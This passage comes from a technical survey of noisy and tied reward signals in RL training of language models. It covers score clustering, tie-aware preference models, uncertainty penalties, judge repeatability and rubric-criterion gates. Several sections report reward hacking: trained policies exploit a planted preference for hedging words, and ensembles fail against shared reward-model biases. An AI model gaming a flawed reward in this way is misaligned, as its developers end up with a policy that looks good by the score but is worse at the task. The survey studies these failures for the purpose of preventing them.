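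The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce named such orderings semiorders in 1956. His example was a long row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. People can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but they can tell the first from the last. A semiorder is enough for comparing pairs, but GRPO needs one number per answer. If the first two of three answers get equal numbers, and so do the last two, then all three numbers are equal and the clear difference between the first and third is lost. Scoring each answer by its clear wins minus its clear losses doesn't help, because the scores are −1, 0 and 1, which separates answers that tied.

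Statisticians met a related problem with raters who declare ties, for which the Bradley–Terry model has no place. Rao and Kupper (1967) added a threshold $\tau$. With $d$ as the reward gap between A and B, their model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\tau), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\tau), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\tau) - \sigma(-d-\tau)$$

At $\tau = 1$, raters call a tie 46% of the time when the scores are equal and 10% of the time when the gap is 3. Davidson (1970) proposed a different formula for ties that keeps the Bradley-Terry odds of A winning rather than B. Both models keep the scores continuous and predict how often raters will call a tie, but a developer still has to decide which answers to treat as equal in training.

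### Reward models that rank well but never tie

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. One of their prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but under Bradley–Terry a gap of 18 means odds of about 66 million to one in favor of Djokovic. Farah also scored slightly below Jack Sock, who won no title there that year.

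This is systematic error, so a policy could learn from it, perhaps by always naming the most famous champion.

To measure the problem, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that each answer has a true quality $u$ that comes in whole-number levels. They then define two quantities at a tolerance $\varepsilon$, below which a gap counts as a tie:

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r_a > r_b + \varepsilon \mid u_a > u_b\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r_a - r_b| \le \varepsilon \mid u_a = u_b\big)$$

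Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher by more than the tolerance. Specificity is the share of equal pairs that the model treats as ties. Most benchmarks for reward models test only discriminative ability.

A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still fail to recognize ties. Suppose each level of quality adds one point to the score, and each score has an error spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. Answers at level 1 then score between 0.5 and 1.5, and answers at level 2 between 1.5 and 2.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly. But two answers at the same level almost never get exactly the same score, so specificity at zero tolerance is 0.

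Raising the tolerance improves specificity at the expense of discriminative ability. Under this error model, the errors in two scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. For answers one level apart, the better one fails to lead by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon^2/2$. The average of the two measures is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\right) + \left(2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2\right)\right] = \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon - \frac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2$$

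The average of discriminative ability and specificity has a slope of $1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\varepsilon$ with respect to the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so it peaks at $\varepsilon = 2/3$. The average there is 5/6, with a discriminative ability of 78% and a specificity of 89%. If there are only two levels, however, a fixed boundary halfway between them gets 100% on both measures, because all the better answers fall on one side and all the worse ones on the other.

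This comparison favors the boundary because it assumes that the developer knows where the two levels meet. If the boundary is off by a quarter of the distance between levels, discriative ability falls to 75%, and specificity falls to 81% if half the equal pairs come from each level. The average is then 78%, which is worse than the average for raw scores with the best tolerance.

The result also depends on weighting the two measures equally. If only 10% of pairs were truly equal, raw scores with no tolerance would classify 90% of adjacent-level and equal pairs correctly, and a tolerance of 2/3 would lower that to 79%.

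With normally distributed errors the levels overlap, so no boundary separates them perfectly. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a boundary at the midpoint still has the higher average at every tolerance below one level. But at the tolerance that suits raw scores best, the advantage shrinks towards zero as the errors become small compared with the distance between levels. If the levels are two standard deviations apart, raw scores with no tolerance rank 92% of unequal pairs correctly and 8% wrongly. The boundary ranks 71% correctly and 2.5% wrongly, and ties the other 27%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more a wrong ranking harms training than a tie does.

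### From dropout to whole-number rewards

In practice nobody knows where the levels meet. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of answers, without retraining the reward model:

1. Score each answer four times with 2% dropout, and use the standard deviation of the four scores as the answer's uncertainty.
2. For each pair, compute the probability that the two scores lie within a tolerance $\Delta$ of each other. If the scores differ by $d$ and their combined standard deviation is $v = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$, this probability is

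$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-d}{v}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-d}{v}\right)$$

3. Merge answers into clusters, starting with the most similar. Complete linkage, the rule for merging, allows two clusters to join only if every pair in the combined cluster passes a minimum probability $p^*$.
4. Replace the scores with whole numbers, giving the cluster with the lowest average score the lowest number, the next cluster one more, and so on.

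Complete linkage handles Luce's problem by forcing each answer into one cluster. Suppose three answers score 0, 0.6 and 1.2, with a threshold of 1 and no uncertainty. A rule that merged any two neighbours within the threshold would put all three in the same cluster. Complete linkage keeps 0 and 1.2 apart and groups the middle answer with whichever is closer, so raising the middle score from 0.59 to 0.61 moves that answer from the bottom cluster to the top one.

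GRPO's division then magnifies that choice. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1 in the first case and 0, 1 and 1 in the second, so the middle answer's advantage goes from −0.71 to +0.71. With the raw scores, it would go from about −0.01 to +0.01. Clustering removes small gaps within a cluster, but it can turn a small gap at a cluster's edge into a full step. The whole numbers also discard the distance between clusters, as win rates do.

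If all the answers fall into one cluster, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the reward part of the update. Clustering lengthened training by about 15% in Viswanathan and colleagues' implementation.

### What clustering does to the rankings

RewardBench 2 has a subset called "Ties", in which a prompt can have several correct answers alongside at least three wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on it. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of their spread. "Strict accuracy" in the table is the benchmark's own measure, the share of prompts on which every correct answer scores above every wrong one.

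| Reward model | Specificity, raw → clustered | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | Strict accuracy, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The raw scores separated more than half of the equally good pairs. Clustering raised the average of specificity and discriminative ability for all four models, with gains ranging from 1.5 points for Skywork V2 to 11.4 for GRM.

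Strict accuracy fell much further than discriminative ability because a single tie between a correct answer and a wrong one fails the whole prompt, which makes it a harsh measure of a method that creates ties on purpose. Still, on about a quarter of the prompts, Skywork V1 no longer scored every correct answer above every wrong one, as it had before. The benchmark's overall score, which also rewards a wide margin between correct and wrong answers, fell for all four models.

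The specificity figures also depend on Viswanathan and colleagues' assumption that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally bad. A reward model therefore loses specificity if it scores a near miss differently from a nonsensical answer, even though that distinction may be useful.

### A planted preference for hedging

The benchmark doesn't show whether ties produce a better policy. For a controlled test, Viswanathan and colleagues built two reward models with a known flaw. In most of the training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest (10% for one model and 20% for the other), the answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

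Policies trained on the raw scores at first got better at following instructions, but as training went on they hedged more and got worse at the task. The decline was larger in the 20% version. One of these policies answered a riddle with a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar", and later inserted "possibly" into sentence after sentence. The policy trained on clustered scores also hedged a little at first, but its answer was the same at step 112 as at step 64. Over three runs, clustering preserved performance on the main task. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well in the 10% version but failed badly in the 20% version.

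The experiment supports clustering in the case the theory describes, where the unwanted preference creates smaller gaps than real differences in quality do. When two answers are equally correct, a little extra hedging leaves them in the same cluster and earns no extra reward. A stronger bias would move answers into a higher cluster and earn the policy a full step of reward. The Wimbledon scores suggest that real reward models can have biases that large, since fame, or whatever else separated Djokovic from Farah, affected the scores more than correctness did.

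### Twenty-four comparisons

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four existing reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty and three training seeds. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from instruction-following and mathematics datasets and half from real chats. They tested the policies on IFEval (following precise instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). They compared raw and clustered scores for each of the 24 combinations of reward model, penalty and test. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and worse by that much in none.

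Ten wins and no losses would be surprising if clustering had no effect, but the 24 comparisons come from only eight pairs of training set-ups, because all three tests evaluate the same policies.

The test for losses is also weak when results vary widely between runs. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, policies trained on raw scores solved an average of 51.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 33.4% for those trained on clustered scores. The 18-point drop doesn't count as a loss because the standard deviation over the clustered runs was 28.3 points. Two normal runs and one near zero would give figures like these. Viswanathan and colleagues report one failed run, in which the policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question, and they saw the same failure with raw scores.

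Raw scores led to broken policies more often than clustered scores did, so part of the benefit of clustering was avoiding breakdowns. A lower learning rate, earlier stopping or GRPO without the division might also have avoided some of them. The 24 comparisons include only raw and clustered scores, so they can't show whether clustering beats these simpler remedies. All the runs used one base model and one training algorithm. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may slow learning, as flat rewards generally do.

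### Is it the noise estimate or just coarser scores?

The method uses dropout passes to estimate how noisy each score is, but its formula makes ties harder to reach as that noise grows. When $p^*$ is 0.8, two answers can join a cluster only if their gap is below roughly $\Delta - 0.84v$, which shrinks with greater uncertainty. Tying answers whose scores can't be distinguished would require a threshold that grows with uncertainty, because the smallest resolvable gap is $1.96v$. The table compares the two thresholds for $\Delta = 10$, the value that Viswanathan and colleagues chose for both Skywork models.

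| Combined standard deviation of the two scores | Smallest resolvable gap | Largest gap that clustering can tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 5.8 |

Under the clustering rule, even two identical scores would not tie if the combined standard deviation were above 7.8. That rule treats answers as different until there is good evidence that the gap is small, while the measurement-theory rule treats them as tied until there is good evidence of a difference. A developer who wants to stop training on noise needs the measurement-theory rule.

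$\Delta$ must therefore produce most of the ties. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1, so choosing it as the tolerance is a judgment about which differences matter and has little to do with measurement error. Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts, for which they had sorted answers into groups of equally good ones. Thirteen prompts can't cover the range of subjects in 60,000, and the right tolerance may differ between a trivia question and an essay.

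Other results also cast doubt on the role of the noise estimate. Averaging four dropout scores, which should reduce that kind of noise, left Skywork V1's specificity at 42.2% and lowered GRM's from 41.4% to 32.0%. Splitting the answers at the median score, which uses no noise estimate, raised specificity to about 60% for every model. This was higher than with clustering for three of the four models, but discriminative ability fell to about 67%.

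More dropout passes didn't help either. Skywork V1's specificity stayed between 43.3% and 43.6% with 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes. But the main results give 52.5% for four passes, so this check probably used other settings, under which clustering barely changed the raw figure of 42.4%. That makes the check less informative. A direct test would run the same clustering with a fixed tolerance and no dropout, but Viswanathan and colleagues don't report one.

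Some researchers see ties as the problem. *IRPM* (2026) describes a reward model that gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs, and breaks most of these ties by averaging eight scores for each answer. An average of eight scores can take many more values than a single score, so it will also separate equally good answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a term to training that enlarges the gaps between close scores. The paper argues that this term won't invent differences because it has no effect when all the scores are exactly equal, but noisy scores almost never are. The protection therefore depends on the paper's other argument, that noise averages out over many prompts, which doesn't apply to a consistent bias such as a preference for famous tennis players.

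### Ties in the preference data

A developer can also deal with ties earlier, when training the reward model. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) sets out a general framework in which a preference label can take several values, with binary labels as a special case. If a label of 1 means that A is better and 0 means that B is better, a tie can be 0.5. The loss for a tied pair is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

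This is lowest at $d = 0$, so each tie label pulls the two scores together. Forced choices between equally good answers have the same effect on average if raters choose at random, but only over many labels.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". Earlier methods set by hand how much more a strong preference counts than a weak one. Its reward model instead learns thresholds that divide the range of possible reward gaps into seven bands. A gap in the middle band most likely means a tie. With a single threshold on each side of zero, the model is the same as Rao and Kupper's.

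They trained three language models as reward models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve cases. On RewardBench, it scored 84.3% with Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, against 80.2% for the best hand-set method, but 76.8% against 80.7% with Zephyr-7B trained on the same data. These results are mixed, although the paper describes the advantage as consistent.

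It also reports that the new reward model's mistakes were much smaller. When the model trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the gap between the two scores averaged 3.83 points, compared with 0.50 for the new method. Part of this difference may come from the scale of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds to stop the scores from growing without limit. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so its gaps may also be larger on pairs it ranks correctly. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

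One of their experiments bears on whether a developer can add ties after training, as clustering does. They fitted thresholds to the score gaps from three finished reward models and used them to predict the labels on 448 new pairs. The predictions matched the exact level for 11% to 16% of pairs, against 30% when the reward model learned its thresholds during training. Guessing among the seven levels would be right 14% of the time, so the thresholds probably fitted badly, and the experiment is weak evidence that ties can't be added later. Even with learned thresholds, the reward model gives each answer a continuous score, so a policy trained on those scores gets no ties unless the developer applies the thresholds again. The tie band is also a semiorder, which means 0 can tie with 0.6, and 0.6 with 1.2, while 0 and 1.2 don't tie.

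Another choice is whether to keep tied pairs or discard them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared the two while training models to predict what happens next in simple puzzles. A program chose whichever of two predictions was closer to the truth, and recorded a tie if they were equally close. The table shows the prediction error after 10,000 labels, averaged over five seeds.

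| Puzzle | Pairs chosen at random: ties excluded / included | Pairs chosen for uncertainty: ties excluded / included |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.023 / 0.021 | 0.022 / 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | 1.26 / 1.27 | 1.32 / 1.27 |
| Sokoban | 0.115 / 0.086 | 0.078 / 0.085 |

Neither option was consistently better, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. These ties were exact and the program never made a mistake, so the result may not apply to people, who also call a tie when they are unsure or in a hurry.

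Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, drop close pairs even when a rater stated a preference. They train a first reward model on all the data, use it to compute the reward gap for every pair, and train a second reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. To check that small gaps mark doubtful labels, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. All twelve verdicts agreed for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, compared with under 40% in the fifth with the smallest.

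They then trained policies on the resulting reward models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the answer people had preferred in the original data.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps only | Share kept by gap size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

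Lin and colleagues tried several shares and report the best one for each policy, which biases the results in the method's favor. But they did the same for the random subsets, and selection by gap size beat those by 6 to 9 points. The second reward models ranked new pairs about as accurately as the others but predicted larger gaps, so a stronger reward relative to the KL penalty may explain some of the gain.

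Dropping close pairs discards information, since "slightly better" labels are right more often than chance, even though people often reverse them on a retest. It also leaves the reward model with no examples of answers that deserve nearly equal scores. Tie labels supply such examples, so they should reduce oversensitivity, whereas dropping pairs might increase it. Neither Afsharrad and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues measured specificity, so this prediction remains untested.

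## Training experiments that average, weight, penalize or drop uncertain scores

A fixed tolerance treats a gap between scores the same way whether those scores are precise or noisy. Other methods estimate how uncertain each score is, then measure uncertain scores again, give them less weight, lower them or discard them. Some methods combine two of these steps.

### Measuring the score again

In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on repeated rubric verdicts. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and an AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, judged each answer five times on every criterion.

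They model the number of passes an answer gets with a beta-binomial distribution. Each answer has its own probability $q$ of passing a criterion, and these probabilities vary around a mean $\mu$. The correlation between two verdicts on the same answer is $\phi$, which is also the reliability of a single verdict. At $\phi = 0$ every answer has the same chance of passing, so all the differences between verdicts are judge noise. At $\phi = 1$ each answer either always passes or always fails. The average of $K$ verdicts, $\bar v$, then has the variance

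$$\text{Var}(\bar v) = \underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)\,\phi}_{\text{stable contrast}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)(1-\phi)}{K}}_{\text{judge noise}}$$

With one verdict per answer, neither the variance nor the probability of the data depends on $\phi$, so no analysis can estimate it. Two verdicts per answer are enough for a rough estimate.

Suppose a judge gives four pass-or-fail verdicts on each of four answers to a medical question. For an answer with $n$ passes, the estimated noise variance of one verdict is $n(4-n)/12$. On the first criterion in the table, only the third answer got mixed verdicts, so the average noise variance across the four answers is 0.25/4, or 0.063. Averaging four verdicts per answer divides this by four, to 0.016. The answers' averages (1, 1, 0.25 and 0) have a variance of 0.266, and subtracting the noise leaves 0.250 for stable contrast.

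| Criterion | Passes out of 4, for each answer | Judge noise | Stable contrast | Estimated reliability | Probability that reliability is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right drug | 4, 4, 1, 0 | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0.94 | 86% |
| Explains the side effects | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 36% |
| Has a suitable tone | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.073 | 0 | 0 | 18% |

On the tone criterion, the averages vary less than they would from noise alone, so the estimated stable contrast is zero. The last column applies the beta-binomial model with Yin and colleagues' prior, which favours low reliability. With four verdicts, the prior probability that reliability is above 0.50 is 41%. For a criterion with an estimated reliability of 0.50, sixteen verdicts are too few to show whether the true reliability is above or below 0.50, and the prior lowers the probability that it is above to 36%.

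Averaging more verdicts makes the score more reliable, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, but the benefit soon levelled off. Raising the number of verdicts, $K$, from five to seven required 40% more judge calls, but changed the trained policies' scores by at most 0.54 points and lowered them in three of four comparisons.

The possible gain depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues had three newer models grade the same 100 answers four times each. The table also lists the smallest resolvable gap between two answers' total scores, in percentage points.

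| Judge | Typical standard deviation over four gradings | Answers with the same total every time | Smallest resolvable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.45 | 76% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.06 | 62% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.42 | 40% | 15.0 |

The standard deviations are averages over answers, which understates the pooled error, so the true gaps are somewhat larger.

### More consistent but less accurate

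In *RAR²*, greedy decoding made the judge more stable without repeated scoring, but the judge agreed less with experts. Compared with ordinary sampling at high reasoning effort, agreement fell by more than 15% on both the medical benchmark and the legal and financial one.

One likely reason is that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, may not produce the most probable verdict. Suppose a judge that samples its reasoning fails an answer 70% of the time, but its most probable opening sentence leads to a pass. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, five sampled verdicts would average about 0.3, a fairly good estimate of the judge's pass rate. With greedy decoding, the judge would pass the answer every time.

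Greedy decoding also makes repeated scoring useless as a check for noise, because every repeat gives the same score. Every gap then looks resolvable, even though the scores are further from the experts' judgments than the noisy ones were.

A developer who chooses judge settings for repeatability may therefore choose a worse judge. It is safer to choose the settings by agreement with experts first, then measure how many repeats they need. In Yin and colleagues' tests, agreement with experts rose as the judge did more reasoning.

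### Trusting the score less

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, estimated a judge's uncertainty without repeating the call. Their judges read the whole rubric and reply with a single digit from 1 to 5. The programming interface of some models also returns the probability of each possible digit. From these probabilities, Liu and colleagues compute the expected rating $E_j$ of judge $j$ and its variance, and give each judge a weight:

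$$c_j = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}_j} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{5\sum_j c_j}$$

If one judge is certain of a 2 and another splits evenly between 3 and 5, their weights are 1 and 0.5. The weighted rating is 2.67, compared with 3 for the plain average. Dividing the weighted rating by five puts it on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Because these judges give no reasoning, the probabilities show how their ratings would vary over many identical calls. When a judge reasons before it rates, the reasoning largely determines the rating, so the same calculation would miss most of the variation between calls.

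Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, and tested its medical answers on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 0.257.

| Judges used in training | How they were combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
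| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | confidence weights, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Plain averaging of the two judges' scores did worse than using DeepSeek alone. Averaging reduces error when the judges are interchangeable, but when one gives better training signals than the other, half of each score comes from the worse judge. Weighting by confidence didn't solve this, since a judge can give a wrong score with high confidence.

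Banerjee and colleagues make training trust a score less by changing the KL penalty. Their method trains the policy $\pi$, which starts as $\pi_0$, to maximize

$$\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. The ordinary version has 1 in place of $\sigma^2$. The variance leaves the score itself unchanged but makes it more costly to move the probability of an uncertain answer away from its starting value.

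They trained 80 policies with each version for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. Mean reward did not differ significantly between the versions, but its variance across the 80 policies was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the new penalty. The new penalty also reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model, from 29% to 5% for GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, but only from 48% to 41% for Mistral-7B with scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

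These results support the method where its assumptions hold. In six of the seven combinations, an AI judge gave a range of plausible scores, training used a random score from that range, and the test treated the midpoint as the true score. The errors therefore averaged zero, so the experiment can't show what happens when the judge is biased.

A stronger penalty could also explain much of the effect. A score range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty for moving away from the starting policy 33 times the ordinary one. Policies that hardly move all end up in about the same place. The benefit shrank when Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scoring scale. They attribute this to the variances becoming more alike, but narrower ranges also weaken the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty of the same average strength might have done nearly as well.

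### Lowering the score

Subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores discourages the policy from producing answers that the reward model may have overrated. Sun and colleagues use a reward model that learns a mean and a spread for each answer, and they subtract ten times an answer's uncertainty from its mean score. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward and with several alternatives, and GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4o's.

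| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five reward models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of five scores | 50.3% | 896 |
| Average of five, minus half their variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Mean score minus learned uncertainty | 54.7% | 960 |

Without the penalty, the new reward model did about as well as the ordinary one. With a penalty five times larger, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

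The gain may not come from caution, though, because their overlap measure counts extreme scores as certain. Suppose most answers score about 0 and every standard deviation is 1. An answer that scores 1 has an overlap of 0.88 and loses 8.8 points, while an answer that scores 4 has an overlap of 0.14 and loses only 1.4. The gap between them grows from 3 points to about 10, so in this case the penalty pushes training harder toward high scores. Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the learned standard deviation itself, which would be more cautious, but it did worse.

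Earlier work lowered uncertain scores by training several reward models. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave one network five output heads and mixed the most confident head's score with the lowest of the five scores. After 800 training steps, average accuracy on general benchmarks was 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than with the most confident head alone. Training on the lowest score beat the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and performance declined late in the run when they trained on the mean.

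They also tried an extreme case in which the scores were random numbers. The policy deteriorated less when it trained on the lowest of five random numbers than on a single one. The lowest of five has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single number, so the noise was weaker. GRPO would lose this protection because its within-group normalization would scale the noise back up.

### Why an ensemble can't see a shared error

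*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. Some kinds of hacking persisted because every reward model in the ensemble made similar errors. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. This fits the explanation, since separately pretrained models have less in common.

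Suppose reward model $k$ gives an answer the score $r_k = u + b + e_k$, where $u$ is what the score should be, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_k$ is an independent error with variance $\sigma^2_e$. The expected average over the models is $u + b$, and the expected variance among them is $\sigma^2_e$. The variance doesn't depend on the shared error, so neither does a penalty based on disagreement.

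Suppose five reward models all overrate hedged answers by 1 point and have independent errors of 0.3. Taking the lowest of the five scores lowers every answer's score by about 0.35 on average, hedged or not, so hedged answers keep their undeserved 1-point advantage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training with an ensemble that has a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased average reward.

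### Discarding the score

*RAR²* uses repeated verdicts mainly to decide which criteria to drop. For each group of answers, it keeps a criterion if there is at least a 55% probability that stable differences between the answers account for at least half the variance of the averaged verdicts. In the worked example, only the criterion about the right drug passes this test. *RAR²* also keeps all criteria with very large weights and any criterion with too little evidence to judge.

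Scores can pass the gate even when individual gaps are too small to resolve. Averaging five verdicts gives a reliability of one half when a single verdict's reliability is only 1/6. At a reliability of one half, the smallest resolvable gap is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the averages, and most pairs of answers will differ by less than that.

Yin and colleagues compared training with the gate to training on every criterion. Both versions averaged five verdicts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the gate. Over five test sets, the gate raised the average score from 30.62 to 33.71 for Qwen3-4B and from 43.85 to 47.51 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The tests scored every criterion, including those the gate had dropped in training. Experts who didn't know which version had written each answer preferred the gated Qwen3-4B on 72 of 100 medical questions and the ungated one on 9, with 19 ties.

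The controls show that which criteria are dropped matters a great deal.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | PRBench, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 46.23 | 18.67 |
| Random criteria dropped | 43.09 | 12.26 |
| Criteria dropped if estimated reliability is below 0.5 | 48.65 | 20.36 |
| Gate at 55% | 49.71 | 20.76 |
| Gate at 40% | 46.71 | 18.85 |
| Gate at 70% | 44.62 | 18.49 |

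The simpler gate, which skips the probability model, achieves most of the gain. It would keep the side-effects criterion in the worked example. The control with random removal is harsher than the real gate, because it hid the same criteria of a prompt throughout training, while the real gate decides afresh for each group of answers. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 40% the gate dropped 1.6% of HealthBench criteria and hardly helped, and at 70% it dropped 25.8% and made results worse. A developer with a different judge would have to find the useful range again.

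Yin and colleagues report that more than 40% of the HealthBench signals were unstable. By their strict definition, a criterion's signal is unstable if at least one of five verdicts dissents on at least five of the 16 answers. Many of these criteria still pass the gate because the answers differ by more than the noise. The share of unstable signals also depends on the judge. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, only 1.27% of GPT-5.5's verdicts differed from the consensus of three. At that rate, an average criterion would have a dissenting verdict on about one answer in 16, so a gate would remove little.

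One other reported improvement is larger than the gate alone could produce. On a sample of legal and financial answers, ungated verdicts disagreed with experts on 27.8% of items. The gate dropped about 15% of the items, so even if every dropped item had been an error, 12.7% should have remained, but the paper reports 1.8%. Something else must have differed between the two measurements, possibly the experts' labels, since the experts could also choose "drop" when labeling items for the gated version.

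Liu and colleagues discard individual answers instead of criteria. If two judges' ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the answer gets the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage is zero. Discarding these answers raised the HealthBench score by 4.0 points with plain averaging and by 3.4 with confidence weights, and gave the best result, 0.364.

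That number is less certain than it seems. The confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not the training seed. In a sweep of thresholds on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the score was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Changing 2% of the rewards is unlikely to lower the score by four points by itself, so scores probably vary by several points between runs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Liu and colleagues trained with five seeds, and the lead over the best single judge (41.2% to 40.6%) was not significant. When a judge from another company regraded the HealthBench answers, the best combination still came first, but plain averaging with dropping fell behind DeepSeek alone.

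The disagreements were also systematic. In four further runs, with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as judges, GPT-4o-mini rated 99.61% of the dropped answers higher than DeepSeek did. In one case, the rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's answer took the opposite position, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. DeepSeek was right, but because the answer was dropped, the policy received no penalty for it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could exclude cases where only one judge detects a safety problem.

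A developer could subtract each judge's group average before comparing the ratings. The filter would then respond only to disagreement about particular answers, not to one judge scoring more harshly than another overall.

### Filters that reward spread

Some methods do the opposite of the reliability gate and give more weight to whatever varies most. POW3R increases a criterion's weight when the current answers differ on it, and DIVA weights criteria by the variance of their scores. RAGEN-2's filter applies the same idea to whole prompts. These methods don't need repeated scores, but they can't distinguish stable differences from noise, so a vague criterion that the judge scores almost at random gets a high weight.

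Spread is still useful, because a criterion that every answer passes provides no training signal. In *RAR²*, POW3R improved on training with all criteria by nearly half as much as the gate did. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, where GPT-5.5 was the judge, POW3R scored 0.9 points above ordinary rubric training and DIVA scored 0.7 points below it, with one training run each. Raw spread is more informative when the judge is consistent, because more of it then reflects real differences between answers.

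### What the methods cost and which errors they reduce

| Method | Scoring per answer | Error it can reduce | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts with a gate | five verdicts per criterion | the judge's random error | the judge's own tastes |
| Two judges with confidence weights and dropping | two ratings | random error and some differences between judges | errors both judges make |
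| Five separate reward models | five passes | chance in training | errors from shared data or pretraining |
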